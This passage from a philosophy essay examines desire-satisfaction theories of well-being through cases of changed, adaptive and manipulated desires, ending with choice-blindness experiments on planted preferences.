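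John Rawls made this objection in a 1982 essay, *Social Unity and Primary Goods*. He argued that people who measured their good by overall satisfaction would have to be ready to take up any new aims, and "even to abandon attachments and loyalties", whenever they could expect more satisfaction from doing so. He called someone like this a bare person.

Ines's life on the ice has a score of 5. She has reached Antarctica (+4) and understands how ice sheets move (+9), but she lives far from her sister (−8). Suppose a pill would replace these three desires with equally strong ones for tap water, tinned soup and a daily walk around the research station. All three are easy to satisfy, so her score would rise to 21. A bare person would take the pill. Ines would probably refuse it, and she does not seem to be mistaken about her own interests.

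People do not always choose what is best for them, and a desire theorist might say that Ines refuses out of loyalty to her sister and her work, much as the woman at the fire put the strangers before herself. But this account implies that Ines would be better off if she stopped caring, and so makes a sacrifice every day she goes on missing her sister, which is hard to believe.

Arneson mentions a distinction that could help. Fulfilling one of your life's aims involves a commitment of the will, which merely satisfying a desire does not, so a theory of what is good for people might treat the two differently. Ines's research would then count for more than the soup. But a pill could presumably produce commitments too. It might make her resolve to walk around the station every day for the rest of her life, and be proud of never missing a day.

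Arneson thinks that counting only informed desires doesn't block the result either. After taking the pill, Ines could still know everything about ice sheets and find them dull, as plenty of well-informed people do. Before taking it, an informed Ines may want to keep her present desires. But a theorist who relies on her refusal has to explain why her informed desires today should settle the matter, rather than the equally informed desires she would have next year.

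### Whose preferences should judge the change

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve works through this problem with a numerical example. He criticizes a measure of welfare that Arneson defended in 1990, which counts only the preferences people would have about their own lives after careful thought with full information. In the example, Paul, a struggling artist, could go to business school, acquire a banker's values and become a successful banker.

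Paul cares about what he values as well as about his circumstances. He would hate to become someone who saw nothing in art. Voorhoeve calls preferences about both circumstances and values "extended preferences." To measure Paul's, Voorhoeve assigns 1 to the best life by Paul's present standards, that of a successful artist who still loves art, and 0 to the worst, that of a struggling artist with a banker's values. Paul's present life gets 0.8 because he would be indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst. Paul gives the life of a successful banker with a banker's values only 0.3. But if he became that banker, he would think he had the best life possible and give it 1.

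If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, business school raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. His wish to keep loving art then counts only if it leads to more satisfaction later. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, business school lowers his welfare to 0.3. But suppose he goes anyway, and years later someone offers to turn him back into an artist. He would be better off accepting according to his old preferences, even though he no longer holds them and thinks his life could not be better.

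Averaging the two sets of preferences, weighted by how long Paul has held each, does not solve the problem. Voorhoeve imagines that Paul loves art for thirty years and then has a banker's preferences for ten. The average would imply that he would be better off taking evening classes to revive his love of art, even though he now sees no value in them.

Some changes of preference don't cause this difficulty. A woman who cares only about pleasure may plan a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant but find on the day that she prefers steak. We can say that she should have the steak, because she always wanted whatever would please her most. Paul has no constant standard for comparing the two careers. He might acquire one if he ranked possible desires only by how easily he could satisfy them. But part of loving someone is wanting to go on loving them, and Voorhoeve argues that a person who ranked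 desires this way would lack the attitudes that friendship, love and devotion to a cause require.

The simple theory has particular trouble with Paul's wish to go on loving art. It can count the wish as a strong desire, but Heathwood requires that a person still have a desire when it is satisfied, and presumably the same goes for frustration. If business school removes Paul's love of art and his wish to keep it at the same moment, he never has the wish while it is frustrated. The theory therefore does not count losing his love of art as bad for him.

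Voorhoeve suggests that public policy should instead use a list of goods that people with different values can all recognize, such as health, leisure and success in one's main endeavours. The list would include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. Critics usually object that such a list doesn't respect each person's own view of her good, but Voorhoeve replies that no measure based on preferences can fully respect that view once preferences can change. This is a good reason for a government to consider using a list, but a list doesn't help Paul much, because one that includes wealth and success might well favor the bank.

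### A machine that makes people want whatever happens

In *The Desire Machine* (*Analysis*, 2024), Forrester takes this kind of change to its limit by imagining a machine that performs minor neurosurgery to make a person want everything that actually happens. She goes back to her ordinary life and nothing frustrates her any more. But because she never wants anything to be different, she loses all motivation to act and becomes lethargic.

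The desire theorist's objection to Nozick's experience machine does not work against Forrester's machine, because a person who has used Forrester's actually gets what she wants. She presumably enjoys it as well, so hedonists have the same problem.

Forrester considers how a desire theorist might say that the change is bad for her. One approach is to judge it by the desires she had before. People tend to bring about what they want, so someone who loses a desire becomes less likely to get what they had wanted. Almost any loss of desire is therefore a mistake by the standards of her old desires. This rules out the machine, but it also implies that adults should never have given up the desires they had as children.

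The other approach is to judge a change by the desires the person will have afterwards. Suppose a man could come to want either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking. He would favor whichever one he came to want, so the two changes are tied. It seems reasonable to break the tie in favor of woodworking because he can do it. But if it is better to have desires that are easier to satisfy, it is best to have desires that the world already satisfies, which are the ones the machine provides.

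One could object that ease should matter only when choosing between pursuits that are both worth taking up. Most people who advise a friend to choose woodworking assume that it is worth doing. But a desire theorist can't easily appeal to this assumption, since on her theory a pursuit is worthwhile for someone only because that person wants it.

### Whether coherence is enough

Some Humeans accept modest rules about how a person's desires should fit together. She should not want both a thing and its opposite, or want something she knows is impossible. She should want the means to her ends, and her desires should be the ones she wants to have. On this view, a change of desire is rational if it makes the whole set more coherent. Someone who enters the machine breaks with her old desires instead of developing them, so she should not enter.

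In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester gives several reasons to think this fails. His desires now are hardly a more coherent version of those he had when he was five, yet growing up was appropriate. Coherence is also too easy to achieve. A person with no desires is perfectly coherent, but would be better off with some. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia also fitted well with his other desires.

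The point about growing up is weaker than it looks, because people grow up gradually, and perhaps each small step made sense given the desires the child had at the time. But if small steps are acceptable, someone could build a slower machine that converts one desire a week, starting with those a person already half wants to lose. After some years, it might leave her as content and lethargic as the faster machine would have.

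Forrester also doubts that anything does for desires what observation does for beliefs. People make their beliefs more coherent in light of what they see and hear, which keeps those beliefs connected to the world. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has suggested that the judgments people make about a life from having lived it could do the same for values. Forrester replies that a person who had used the machine would judge her life to be excellent. Each of us has also lived only one life, which is very little data.

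His most serious objection is that even if coherence shows that a person should not enter the machine, the desire theory still implies that she would be better off inside. We would then need to explain why she should choose the life that is worse for her when only her own good is at stake.

### Weighting desires by how fitting they are

Forrester's own proposal is to think of desire as similar to fear and admiration. Fear fits something that could harm you, and admiration fits something admirable. He thinks that a desire represents its object as good and fits that object to the extent that it really is desirable. A satisfied desire then adds more to a person's well-being the more fitting it is. If we keep the earlier weighting by strength, and consider only satisfied desires:

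well-being = the sum, over her satisfied desires, of (strength × fittingness)

A person who has used the machine wants every injustice that occurs to occur, and these desires are not fitting. Forrester says that her desires for everything to stay as it is are not fitting either. He concludes that her well-being is lower than before, even though she has more satisfied desires.

That depends on the weights. Suppose Ines's satisfied desires have a total strength of 13 and an average fittingness of 0.9, which gives her 11.7. The machine gives her 10,000 new satisfied desires of strength 1, about matters such as where each pigeon lands. Even if their average fittingness is only 0.01, they add 100. Forrester allows that unfitting desires may still contribute something when satisfied. To get his result, he therefore needs most of the new desires to add nothing or subtract from the total, or else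 a limit on how much trivial desires can add together. A desire for injustice plausibly adds nothing, but it is less clear why a harmless interest in pigeons would add nothing, since he thinks fittingness comes in degrees.

A Humean will reject the proposal because she denies that desires represent anything as good. Forrester accepts that he has partly given up the idea that a person's good depends only on her own attitudes. He adds that what is fitting can vary from one creature to another, as it is fitting for his dog to want dog food but not for him. Even so, his theory is close to Lauinger's hybrid theory. The main difference is that Forrester lets an object's worth vary by degrees and multiplies by it, while Lauinger treats worth as a condition that an object either meets or fails.

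### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

Parfit showed in 1984 that the problem does not require a machine. In a passage that Plant quotes, Parfit offers to inject someone with an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit promises her a supply for life, so she will never feel that pain. The injections have no pleasant or unpleasant effects, and she will otherwise spend her days as she does now.

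If each morning's desire has a strength of 10 and she lives another forty years, the drug adds 146,000 to her total. Counting her craving as a single lasting desire would make this figure much smaller, but still above zero. Parfit found it hard to believe that the drug would make her life any better.

Several restrictions that deal with the case of the stranger on the train don't help here. The woman knows that she has had her injection, it is part of her own life, and she probably wants it for her own sake. Bruckner's condition might work better, because she may be unable to say what attracts her to an injection she doesn't enjoy. Parfit thought the global version of the desire theory gave the right answer, since few people who considered the two lives as wholes would choose addiction.

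Christoph Fehige drew a more radical conclusion in 1998. He imagines that someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. This does not seem to do Kate a favor. Fehige concludes that "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences". On his view, which he calls antifrustrationism, a frustrated desire is bad for a person, and a satisfied desire is no better for her than having no desire.

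Peter Singer has compared creating and satisfying desires to keeping a ledger. Creating a desire enters a debit, and satisfying it merely cancels the debit. This explains why we might refuse Parfit's offer but still make sure that someone already addicted never runs out of the drug. Her desire each morning enters a new debit, which the injection cancels.

Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, sets antifrustrationism beside three other ways of adding up desires. We can count the total strength of a person's satisfied desires, or the share of her total desire that is satisfied. We can also subtract the frustrated desires from the satisfied ones, as the simple theory does, or count only the frustrated ones, as Fehige does. The four methods give different results for Ines on the ice:

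| | Total satisfied | Share satisfied | Satisfied minus frustrated | Frustrated only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines misses her sister | 13 | 0.62 | 5 | −8 |
| Her sister takes a job at the research station | 21 | 1 | 21 | 0 |
| A pill removes her wish to be near her sister | 13 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| A pill replaces that wish with an equally strong desire for tap water | 21 | 1 | 21 | 0 |
| A pill adds a desire for tap water of strength 8, and she still misses her sister | 21 | 0.72 | 13 | −8 |

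On all four methods, replacing Ines's wish to have her sister nearby is exactly as good for her as satisfying it. Fehige's method is the only one that assigns no value to adding the desire for tap water. But on that method, removing her wish without replacing it is also as good as satisfying it.

Hemmerich illustrates this drawback with Beth, who is in prison and badly wants to be free. She could try to escape through a secret tunnel and would probably succeed. A fellow inmate offers her a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom. Her other desires would be about as frustrated outside as they are in prison. On Fehige's view, Beth should take the pill if she cares only about her own well-being, since the tunnel might not work and the pill will. Hemmerich finds this absurd. The simple theory avoids this result. The pill would raise Beth's score by ending a frustration, but getting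 the freedom she wants would raise it twice as much, so a tunnel that will probably work is the better bet. But the theory has the same result for a stronger pill that would make her want to stay in her cell as much as she now wants to leave.

Antifrustrationism is also bleak. It implies that a life in which a person gets everything she wants is no better for her than never having existed, and that a life with even one frustrated desire is worse for her than never having existed. Fehige accepts this. Singer considered adding a fixed amount to everyone's score so that ordinary lives would come out above zero, but he conceded that this looks arbitrary. Hemmerich also describes Anna, who is so depressed that she has lost every desire except to lie in bed all day. She does so, and on Fehige's view nobody could be better off than she is. Measuring welfare by the share of desires satisfied has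 the same result.

The political philosopher Brian Barry tried to make a similar point without the pessimism. Replying to Rawls in 1989, he argued that it is good for the wants people actually have to be satisfied, but that nobody need think it good to have as many satisfied wants as possible. This would explain why Ines needn't take the pill. But it is hard to say which wants a person actually has when a choice concerns a long stretch of her life. A carefree twenty-year-old may want nothing in particular for her old age, but saving some money now will still benefit her. If her future desires count, it is not obvious why the desires the pill would give Ines shouldn't count too.

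### Wanting what you already have

Hemmerich thinks that anyone who rejects Fehige's view faces a further problem. Gertrude turns 80 and starts to want, for its own sake, to have lived past 70. This desire is already satisfied, so on the other methods she is immediately better off, unless all her desires were satisfied before. She can then improve her life again by wanting to have lived past 65, and then past 60.

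These desires are about Dorothy's own life, and they would survive full information. They aren't bizarre either, since many people want to live past 70. We could refuse to count desires that are already satisfied when they begin, but Hemmerich shows that this leads to odd distinctions. A desire to live past 50 would count if Dorothy formed it one second before her fiftieth birthday, but not if she formed it a second later.

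He adds that this makes it harder to accept that pointless desires can benefit people. We may grant that counting grass is good for a very unusual man, but we are now supposed to accept that any reader who doesn't care about arithmetic would be better off if she came to want 396 + 575 to equal 971.

A desire theorist can question whether Gertrude really has the desire. Hemmerich asks us to imagine that she forms it without feeling glad or grateful, or consciously appreciating that she has lived so long. On the account Fehige gives in *Instrumentalism*, a person desires something only if she would be pleased when she fully pictured it. If the thought of having reached 70 wouldn't please Gertrude, she doesn't desire it in that sense. If it would, it is much less absurd to say that her life is slightly better for it, though a hedonist will attribute the improvement to the pleasure. This reply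 doesn't help against the desire machine, because a thorough enough machine could make people pleased as well.

### When people stop wanting what they cannot have

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used it in *Sour Grapes* (1983) as a model of adaptive preferences, the preferences that people form or change because the alternatives are out of reach. Nobody changes the fox's desires with a pill, and he doesn't choose to change them himself, as someone might by cultivating a taste for beer. If his well-being depends only on his current desires, then once he stops wanting the grapes, keeping them from him does him no harm.

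Arneson reads Elster as distinguishing autonomy from utility and holding that both improve a person's life. On this reading, the fox could be fully satisfied and still have lost something of value, because he didn't shape the desire himself.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made the same kind of objection about poverty and the position of women. People deprived for a long time may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. If we measure their well-being by their satisfied desires, we will underestimate how badly other people have treated them. Sen and Nussbaum proposed that we look instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life.

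The simple theory accounts for deprivation better than this suggests. Suppose a girl in a village where only boys go to school wants to learn to read, with a strength of 9. Her other desires add up to +6.

| | Score |
| --- | --- |
| She goes to school | 6 + 9 = 15 |
| She stays at home and wants to read | 6 − 9 = −3 |
| She stays at home and no longer wants to read | 6 |

According to the theory, excluding her still harms her after she has given up, because giving up makes up for only half of the loss. She would be better off at school, and even better off if reading led her to other things she came to care about.

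Her resignation is a bigger problem for the evidential claim that what people want is a sign of what is good for them. If someone asked the girl whether she wanted to go to school, she would say no. Hausman and McPherson can allow for occasional misleading preferences, but if most of the women in a region have adapted to the same exclusion, their preferences will all mislead in the same direction, and more interviews won't correct the error.

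The constitutive claim faces a problem only if the girl acquires a new desire to replace the old one. Suppose she comes to want, with a strength of 9, to keep house exactly as her mother did, and she does so. Her score at home is now 15, the same as at school. A desire theorist can say, probably rightly, that real people rarely adapt so completely, but must still accept that a girl who did would have lost nothing. Objective list theorists can say that she has lost knowledge.

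It would be a mistake to avoid this by ignoring every desire that began as a response to deprivation. The girl who now loves her house would be worse off if somebody burned it down, and it is hard to explain all of that loss without counting her desire.

### Who decides that a preference is adaptive

Adapting can also be sensible. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love conducting has changed her desires because her old ones were out of reach, and few people would say she is deceiving herself. Everyone's options are limited in some way, and people drop most of what they once wanted without regret. Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that we can distinguish them from the fox's by how the person appraises them on reflection.

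The pianist would easily pass this test. It may be less useful for the girl, because someone who has learned to expect little may reflect carefully and still approve of what she wants. If we reject her approval because she has learned to expect little, we are relying on something other than her own appraisal.

Voorhoeve meets the same difficulty when he sets aside changes of preference that result from oppression or from an "unduly limiting environment", saying that such causes might discredit a person's later view of her own welfare. That seems right, but an environment is unduly limiting only if it denies people something they ought to have. A desire theorist who uses this idea needs to explain what people ought to have without assuming that some things are good for them whatever they want.

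Serene Khader, who writes about development work and the empowerment of women, objects to how outsiders use the label. Calling a woman's preference adaptive can suggest that she can't judge her own life. If she lets her husband's family eat first, an aid worker may conclude that she thinks she deserves less food. She may instead have worked out that a quarrel would leave her homeless. In that case her basic desires haven't adapted. She wants food and safety as much as anyone does, and she has chosen the best available way to get them. Khader still thinks that some preferences are bad for the people who have them, namely those incompatible with a basically flourishing life. This lets her criticize a preference without treating the woman as a dupe, but it relies on a standard of flourishing that does not come from the woman's desires.

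Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they do not wish they weren't disabled. Some philosophers discount these reports as adaptation to misfortune. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes objects that this assumes disability is a misfortune, which is the point in dispute. People adapt to all sorts of facts about their bodies, but nobody tells someone who likes being tall that she has merely got used to it. We are suspicious of contentment only where we already believe that the fact is a misfortune.

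The reports could still be mistaken, as anyone's could. But people who became disabled as adults have lived both ways, so by Mill's standard they are better placed to compare the two lives than someone who has never been disabled. A critic can say that their present circumstances have shaped their view, but this is also true of the critic.

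## Manipulated desires, and what makes the source of a desire good or bad

Advertisers set out to change what people want, whereas nobody arranged for the fox to stop wanting grapes. Suppose a woman who has never thought about coats sees a campaign for a red one and comes to long for it. She buys it and enjoys owning it. A critic of the desire theory may still feel that the longing was the company's doing, and that satisfying it did her less good than satisfying a desire of her own would have. On the simple theory, the source of her desire makes no difference to how much good satisfying it does her.

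### Wants that producers create

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith asked why rich countries still treated higher production as urgent. He thought it contrary to common sense that people's wants stay just as pressing however much they have. But he admitted that this was hard to prove, since nobody can say for sure that hunger is more painful than envy of a neighbor's new car. So he turned from the strength of wants to their origin. Producers create many of the wants that their goods then satisfy, partly by advertising and partly because people come to want what they see their neighbors buying. He called this the dependence effect. He argued that satisfying such a want cannot justify the production, because without the production nobody would have had the want.

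Galbraith illustrated the point by imagining a man whom demons visit every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. He thought we should applaud any effort to find the man these goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

There are two complaints about desires that advertisers create. One is Fehige's complaint about satisfied extra desires, which applies equally to desires that people give themselves. The other is that a desire matters less if it did not begin with the person who has it.

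The economist and philosopher Friedrich Hayek (1961) attacked the second complaint in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’*. Apart from the wants for food, shelter and sex, he argued, people learn nearly everything they want from other people. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any. If a want were unimportant just because production created it, literature would be worthless, and so would most of civilization. Hayek added that producers may together shape people's wants, but no single producer can decide what people will want, because each competes with the others and with every other influence on people's tastes.

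The example of literature shows that a worthwhile desire need not originate with the person who has it. If outside influence were itself a fault, almost every desire would be faulty. But it doesn't follow that every kind of outside influence is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) makes a similar point with a crowded subway car. The passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

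Michael Phillips reviewed a large body of evidence in 1997 and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate the power of advertising.

### What counts as manipulation

If some outside influences spoil a desire and others do not, manipulation is the obvious candidate for one that does. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is.

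Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition fits a man who slowly convinces his wife that her memory is failing, but not a teenager who nags his mother for a new phone. The teenager hides neither what he is doing nor what he wants, yet most people would call nagging manipulative.

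Others think that manipulators bypass reason. If this means that the target does no reasoning at all, the clearest example is a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink, but such messages probably don't work the way people imagine. This definition also leaves out the mother who gives in to nagging, since she has thought about it. If bypassing reason means influencing someone by anything other than reasons, the definition covers too much. It includes a doctor who shows a photograph of a diseased lung to a smoker who already knows all the facts, and people who dress more smartly for an interview than they will for the job, though neither seems manipulative.

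A third group says that manipulators give people faulty attitudes. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for such states. Iago manipulates Othello by making him suspicious and jealous without cause. But the nagged mother may have no faulty attitude, since she may see the matter clearly and buy the phone to get some peace. Noggle argued in 2025 that people who give in to pressure like this do make a mistake, because they act against their better judgment. It is debatable whether the mother acts against hers.

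The nagging is not much of a problem for a theory of well-being, because it changes the mother's situation but not her basic desires. She still wants peace and to keep her money. The troubling cases are those in which someone changes what a person wants for its own sake. Noggle's account, which explicitly covers desires, seems best suited to them.

Calling a desire faulty requires a standard that desires can fall short of. A belief falls short if it is false, but Humeans deny that basic desires have any comparable standard. A critic who calls a desire faulty because it came from manipulation, and calls the influence manipulation because it produced a faulty desire, is reasoning in a circle. Some philosophers avoid this by using the manipulator's own standards, so that a man manipulates his sister if he tries to make her want something he considers worthless. That may tell us when he is behaving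 badly, but it doesn't tell us whether her desire is faulty, because he could be wrong about what is worthless and she could end up wanting something excellent.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks no definition of manipulation will cover every case, and that influences can only resemble clear examples of it more or less closely. He says it is manipulation to use non-rational means to put an insecure person at ease, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Cass Sunstein (2025) proposes a legal right against manipulation, which he applies to AI among other things, and thinks an approximate definition is enough for the law. Neither gives us a reason to discount a desire just because its source counts as manipulation, so we would have to know what the influence did to the person.

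### Four ways of coming to love marathons

Some philosophers have therefore asked what makes the source of a desire good. Most of them were trying to explain when a desire is a person's own, or when she is autonomous, that is, governs her own life. But a desire theorist could use their tests and count only the desires that pass.

Consider four women who want to run marathons, all for its own sake and all equally strongly.

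- Ruth ran shorter races for two years, thought about the hours of training and the risk to her knees, and decided that marathons were for her.
- Una's parents are both runners and took her to races from the age of four. She has never asked herself why she wants to run.
- Clare's coach, who earns a fee for every entrant, secretly put a drug that lifts the mood into her water whenever she ran a long way. After a year, the mere thought of a marathon thrilled her, and he stopped.
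- Mona saw an advertisement in which beginners chat and laugh through the last few miles. The company had filmed them on a short jog.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug but also want this desire not to move him, and when he takes the drug, he feels defeated by the craving. Another addict may have the same craving and be glad of it. On Frankfurt's view, only the second addict identifies with his craving. His test is whether a person wants to be moved by the desire she has. All four runners may well pass, because each may be delighted to be someone who wants to run marathons.

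John Christman thought this left out a desire's history. In 1991 he proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to that process. He later asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire when she reflected on how it arose. Both versions require that nothing has impaired her ability to reflect. Clare would probably have resisted if she had known what her coach was doing. Una would probably accept what her parents did, unless she learned that they had been cold to her on days she didn't run.

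Rosati, the critic of full-information theories, puts more weight on a person's own capacities for evaluating things. On this approach, a desire has a good source if the person used those capacities to form it. Ruth did, and so did Una to some extent, if her parents let her try other things and encouraged her to say what she thought of them. Clare's coach made her judgment irrelevant. Mona used her judgment, but the company had given her false information.

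The last test is whether the desire responds to the worth of its object. Suppose running marathons is worthwhile because it takes endurance and brings people together. Ruth wants to run for reasons like these. Clare's coach could have used the same drug to make her thrill at the thought of counting lamp posts, so the worth of marathons does not explain her desire. Mona was responding to an easy, sociable event that does not exist.

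| | Ruth: reflection | Una: upbringing | Clare: covert conditioning | Mona: misleading advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does she want to have the desire? (Frankfurt) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would she accept how she came to have it? (Christman) | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| Did she form it by using her own capacity to evaluate? (Rosati) | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, but on false material |
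| Did it arise in response to what marathons are worth? | Yes | Partly | No | No |

A Humean can use the first two tests without giving up anything, because they depend only on the woman's own attitudes. The last test requires that some things are worth wanting whatever anyone thinks of them. Rosati's test falls in between. A Humean can accept that people have a capacity to evaluate things and can use it well or badly by their own standards, but must deny that using it well means getting the right answer about what is worth wanting.

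Clare's case is a problem for Christman's test. When she finds out about the drug, she will probably be furious, but she may be furious with her coach and still glad to be a runner. It is not obvious which reaction should count. A more easygoing woman with the same history might say that the coach had done her a favor. If the test depends on such reactions, the same source of a desire can be good for one woman and bad for another.

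The tests also treat a desire as if it had only one source. Three years after the last doctored bottle, Clare may be running because she loves the cold mornings and the people she trains with. Mona may have discovered in her first race that the advertisement was nonsense, and found that she liked actual racing better than what it had promised. If a person's own experience of what she wants sustains her desire, how the desire started seems to matter much less. Likewise, Ruth thought carefully when she was thirty, but if she still runs at fifty only because she is afraid to stop, her early reflection no longer gives much reason to think her desire is a good one.

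### When a manipulator plants the approval as well

Clare's coach changed only one of her desires, so she was able to object when she found out. A more thorough coach could have prevented this by also conditioning her to be proud of loving marathons and to believe that any method of getting people to run is a kindness. She would then endorse her desire and, once she learned how she got it, endorse the conditioning too.

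Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He thought that what matters is how a person's desires fit together now, and that someone given a whole new character by a manipulator can be as responsible for her conduct as anyone else. Gary Watson had raised a related difficulty in 1975, which is that a desire about a desire is only another desire, and it is hard to see why it should have any special authority. If we must check the source of Clare's wish to run, we should presumably also check the source of her wish to have that wish, and there is no obvious place to stop.

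Christman's condition that nothing has impaired her reflection is meant to deal with the thorough coach, who interfered with the standards she uses to reflect. But Una's parents gave her standards too. Perhaps they taught her that getting up early builds character. Hayek's point about novels also applies here, since people learn from others how to judge their desires as well as what to desire. Christman needs a way to distinguish teaching from tampering that doesn't just depend on whether he approves of the results.

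The most promising answer is that good teaching leaves a person better able to question what she learned. Una's parents may have made her a runner, but if they also taught her to ask for reasons, she can ask whether running is worth her Sundays. The thorough coach made sure that Clare would never ask this. The answer seems right but incomplete, because it concerns how a person's mind works afterwards more than where her desires came from. A coach who drugged Clare into loving marathons while secretly sharpening her judgment would largely meet this standard.

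Alfred Mele described a purer case in 1995. A dean wants a philosopher in his department to work as hard as her most industrious colleague, so he hires brainwashers to give her the colleague's values while she sleeps. She wakes up caring about philosophy exactly as the colleague does, and for the same reasons. Mele concluded that only the colleague is autonomous, even though their values match, so autonomy must depend partly on how a person came to have her values.

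It is harder to believe that her later well-being depends on history in the same way. Suppose both women spend the next twenty years writing books they care about and are glad to have written. If the books are good for the colleague, it would be odd to deny that they are good for the victim too. The victim did lose her old, more relaxed life, which she may have valued a great deal. But this is the same as Paul's problem with business school, and it would arise even if nobody had manipulated her.

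Suppose a small stroke, instead of the brainwashers, had given her the same new values. Nobody would have wronged her, but her new enthusiasm would be just as foreign to her old self, and she would have lost just as much. So another person's role in the change seems to matter mainly to whether we should blame someone.

### Choosing one face and defending another

Overnight brainwashing is a thought experiment, but psychologists have found a way to make people in a laboratory approve of something slightly more. They tell people that they chose an option they had actually rejected, then ask them to explain why. Psychologists call the failure to notice the switch "choice blindness."

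In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether such a switch also affects people's later preferences. They showed 40 people, mostly students, 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, showing each pair for four seconds. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, and the participant pointed to the face she found more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter handed her the chosen photograph and she explained her choice, but in three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand her the photograph she had rejected.

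Participants noticed 11% of the switches at once and another 9% when they rated the faces. They claimed to have noticed a further 13% when the experimenter questioned them at the end. They never noticed the other two thirds. Later in the session, they chose between the same pairs again, this time with no switches. They picked the same face as before 93.3% of the time if there had been no switch the first time, but only 56.6% of the time if there had been one. If they had not noticed the switch, the figure was 43.8%, so they chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not.

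Extra exposure to the rejected face does not by itself explain the effect. Johansson and colleagues gave 20 other people the photograph they had rejected to look at for ten seconds, without pretending that they had chosen it. These people repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% in a new group of 20 who went through the card trick.

The design also avoids a flaw in older experiments on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In those experiments, people rated some pictures, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated the pictures again. Their rating of the chosen picture usually rose. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the same thing happens when people give both sets of ratings before they choose. Ratings are imprecise, and a person's choice partly reveals which picture she liked better all along. In the experiment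 with faces, the experimenters decided which face a participant would believe she had chosen, so the preference she already had cannot explain why her rating of the rejected face rose.

People seem to like an option more because they believe they chose it. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which people "chose" between holiday destinations that they had not consciously seen, thinking that their unconscious minds had picked the one they liked. In fact, there were no destinations to see. People still came to like the supposed choice more, but not if they thought a computer had made it. Johansson and colleagues note that a follow-up study found that some of the change remained up to three years later.

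The effect on faces may fade much sooner. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, who spotted 16.9% of the switches as they happened. On the same day, a switch reduced the gap between people's ratings of the chosen and the rejected face from 0.91 to 0.38, measured in standard deviations of each person's ratings. When 25 of them rated the faces again online about two weeks later, the gaps were 0.58 without a switch and 0.55 with one. With so few people, the study could have missed a small lasting effect, but the large same-day effect had disappeared.

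The trick also works with convictions, which is more surprising because few people have any stake in which of two strangers is prettier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed two of people's answers to a survey of moral opinions, and 69% of them missed at least one reversal. Many then argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to questions that divided the two main coalitions. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and the false answers influenced how they said they would vote. When Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the method in Argentina, voting intentions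 did not change. People there were also less confident about the altered answers even when they did not detect the changes, so they may have partly registered them.

The best evidence that such changes can last comes from Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They asked 140 people at a Swedish university to mark on a tablet, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, but the tablet had moved two of the four to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the other half also had to explain them. Everyone could correct an answer that looked wrong.

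Participants corrected 48.4% of the altered answers and accepted the rest. A few minutes later they answered the same questions on paper. Where they had accepted a false answer, 73% of their new answers were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the originals, compared with 11% for unaltered questions. After about a week the figures were 41% and 12%. Where they had corrected the false answer, only 10% of their new answers had changed sides on either occasion. Strandberg and colleagues report fully replicating these findings with 232 people.

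Among people who had accepted a false answer, those who had to give reasons for it moved about ten points further from their original view than those who merely confirmed it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect a planted attitude by asking the person to reflect on it. The people who gave reasons did reflect, but finding reasons made them hold more firmly an opinion that had been planted using a tablet. They could just as easily meet Bruckner's condition that a person must be able to say what attracts her.

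Christman's test does better here, because it depends on how people would react if they knew the true history. People who noticed that the experimenter had switched the photographs picked their original choice again 82.5% of the time, and people who corrected the answers on the tablet hardly changed their views. The test is difficult to apply in practice, because a person who doesn't know that anyone has interfered with her has no reason to look for interference, and will give an honest but false account of where her preference came from.

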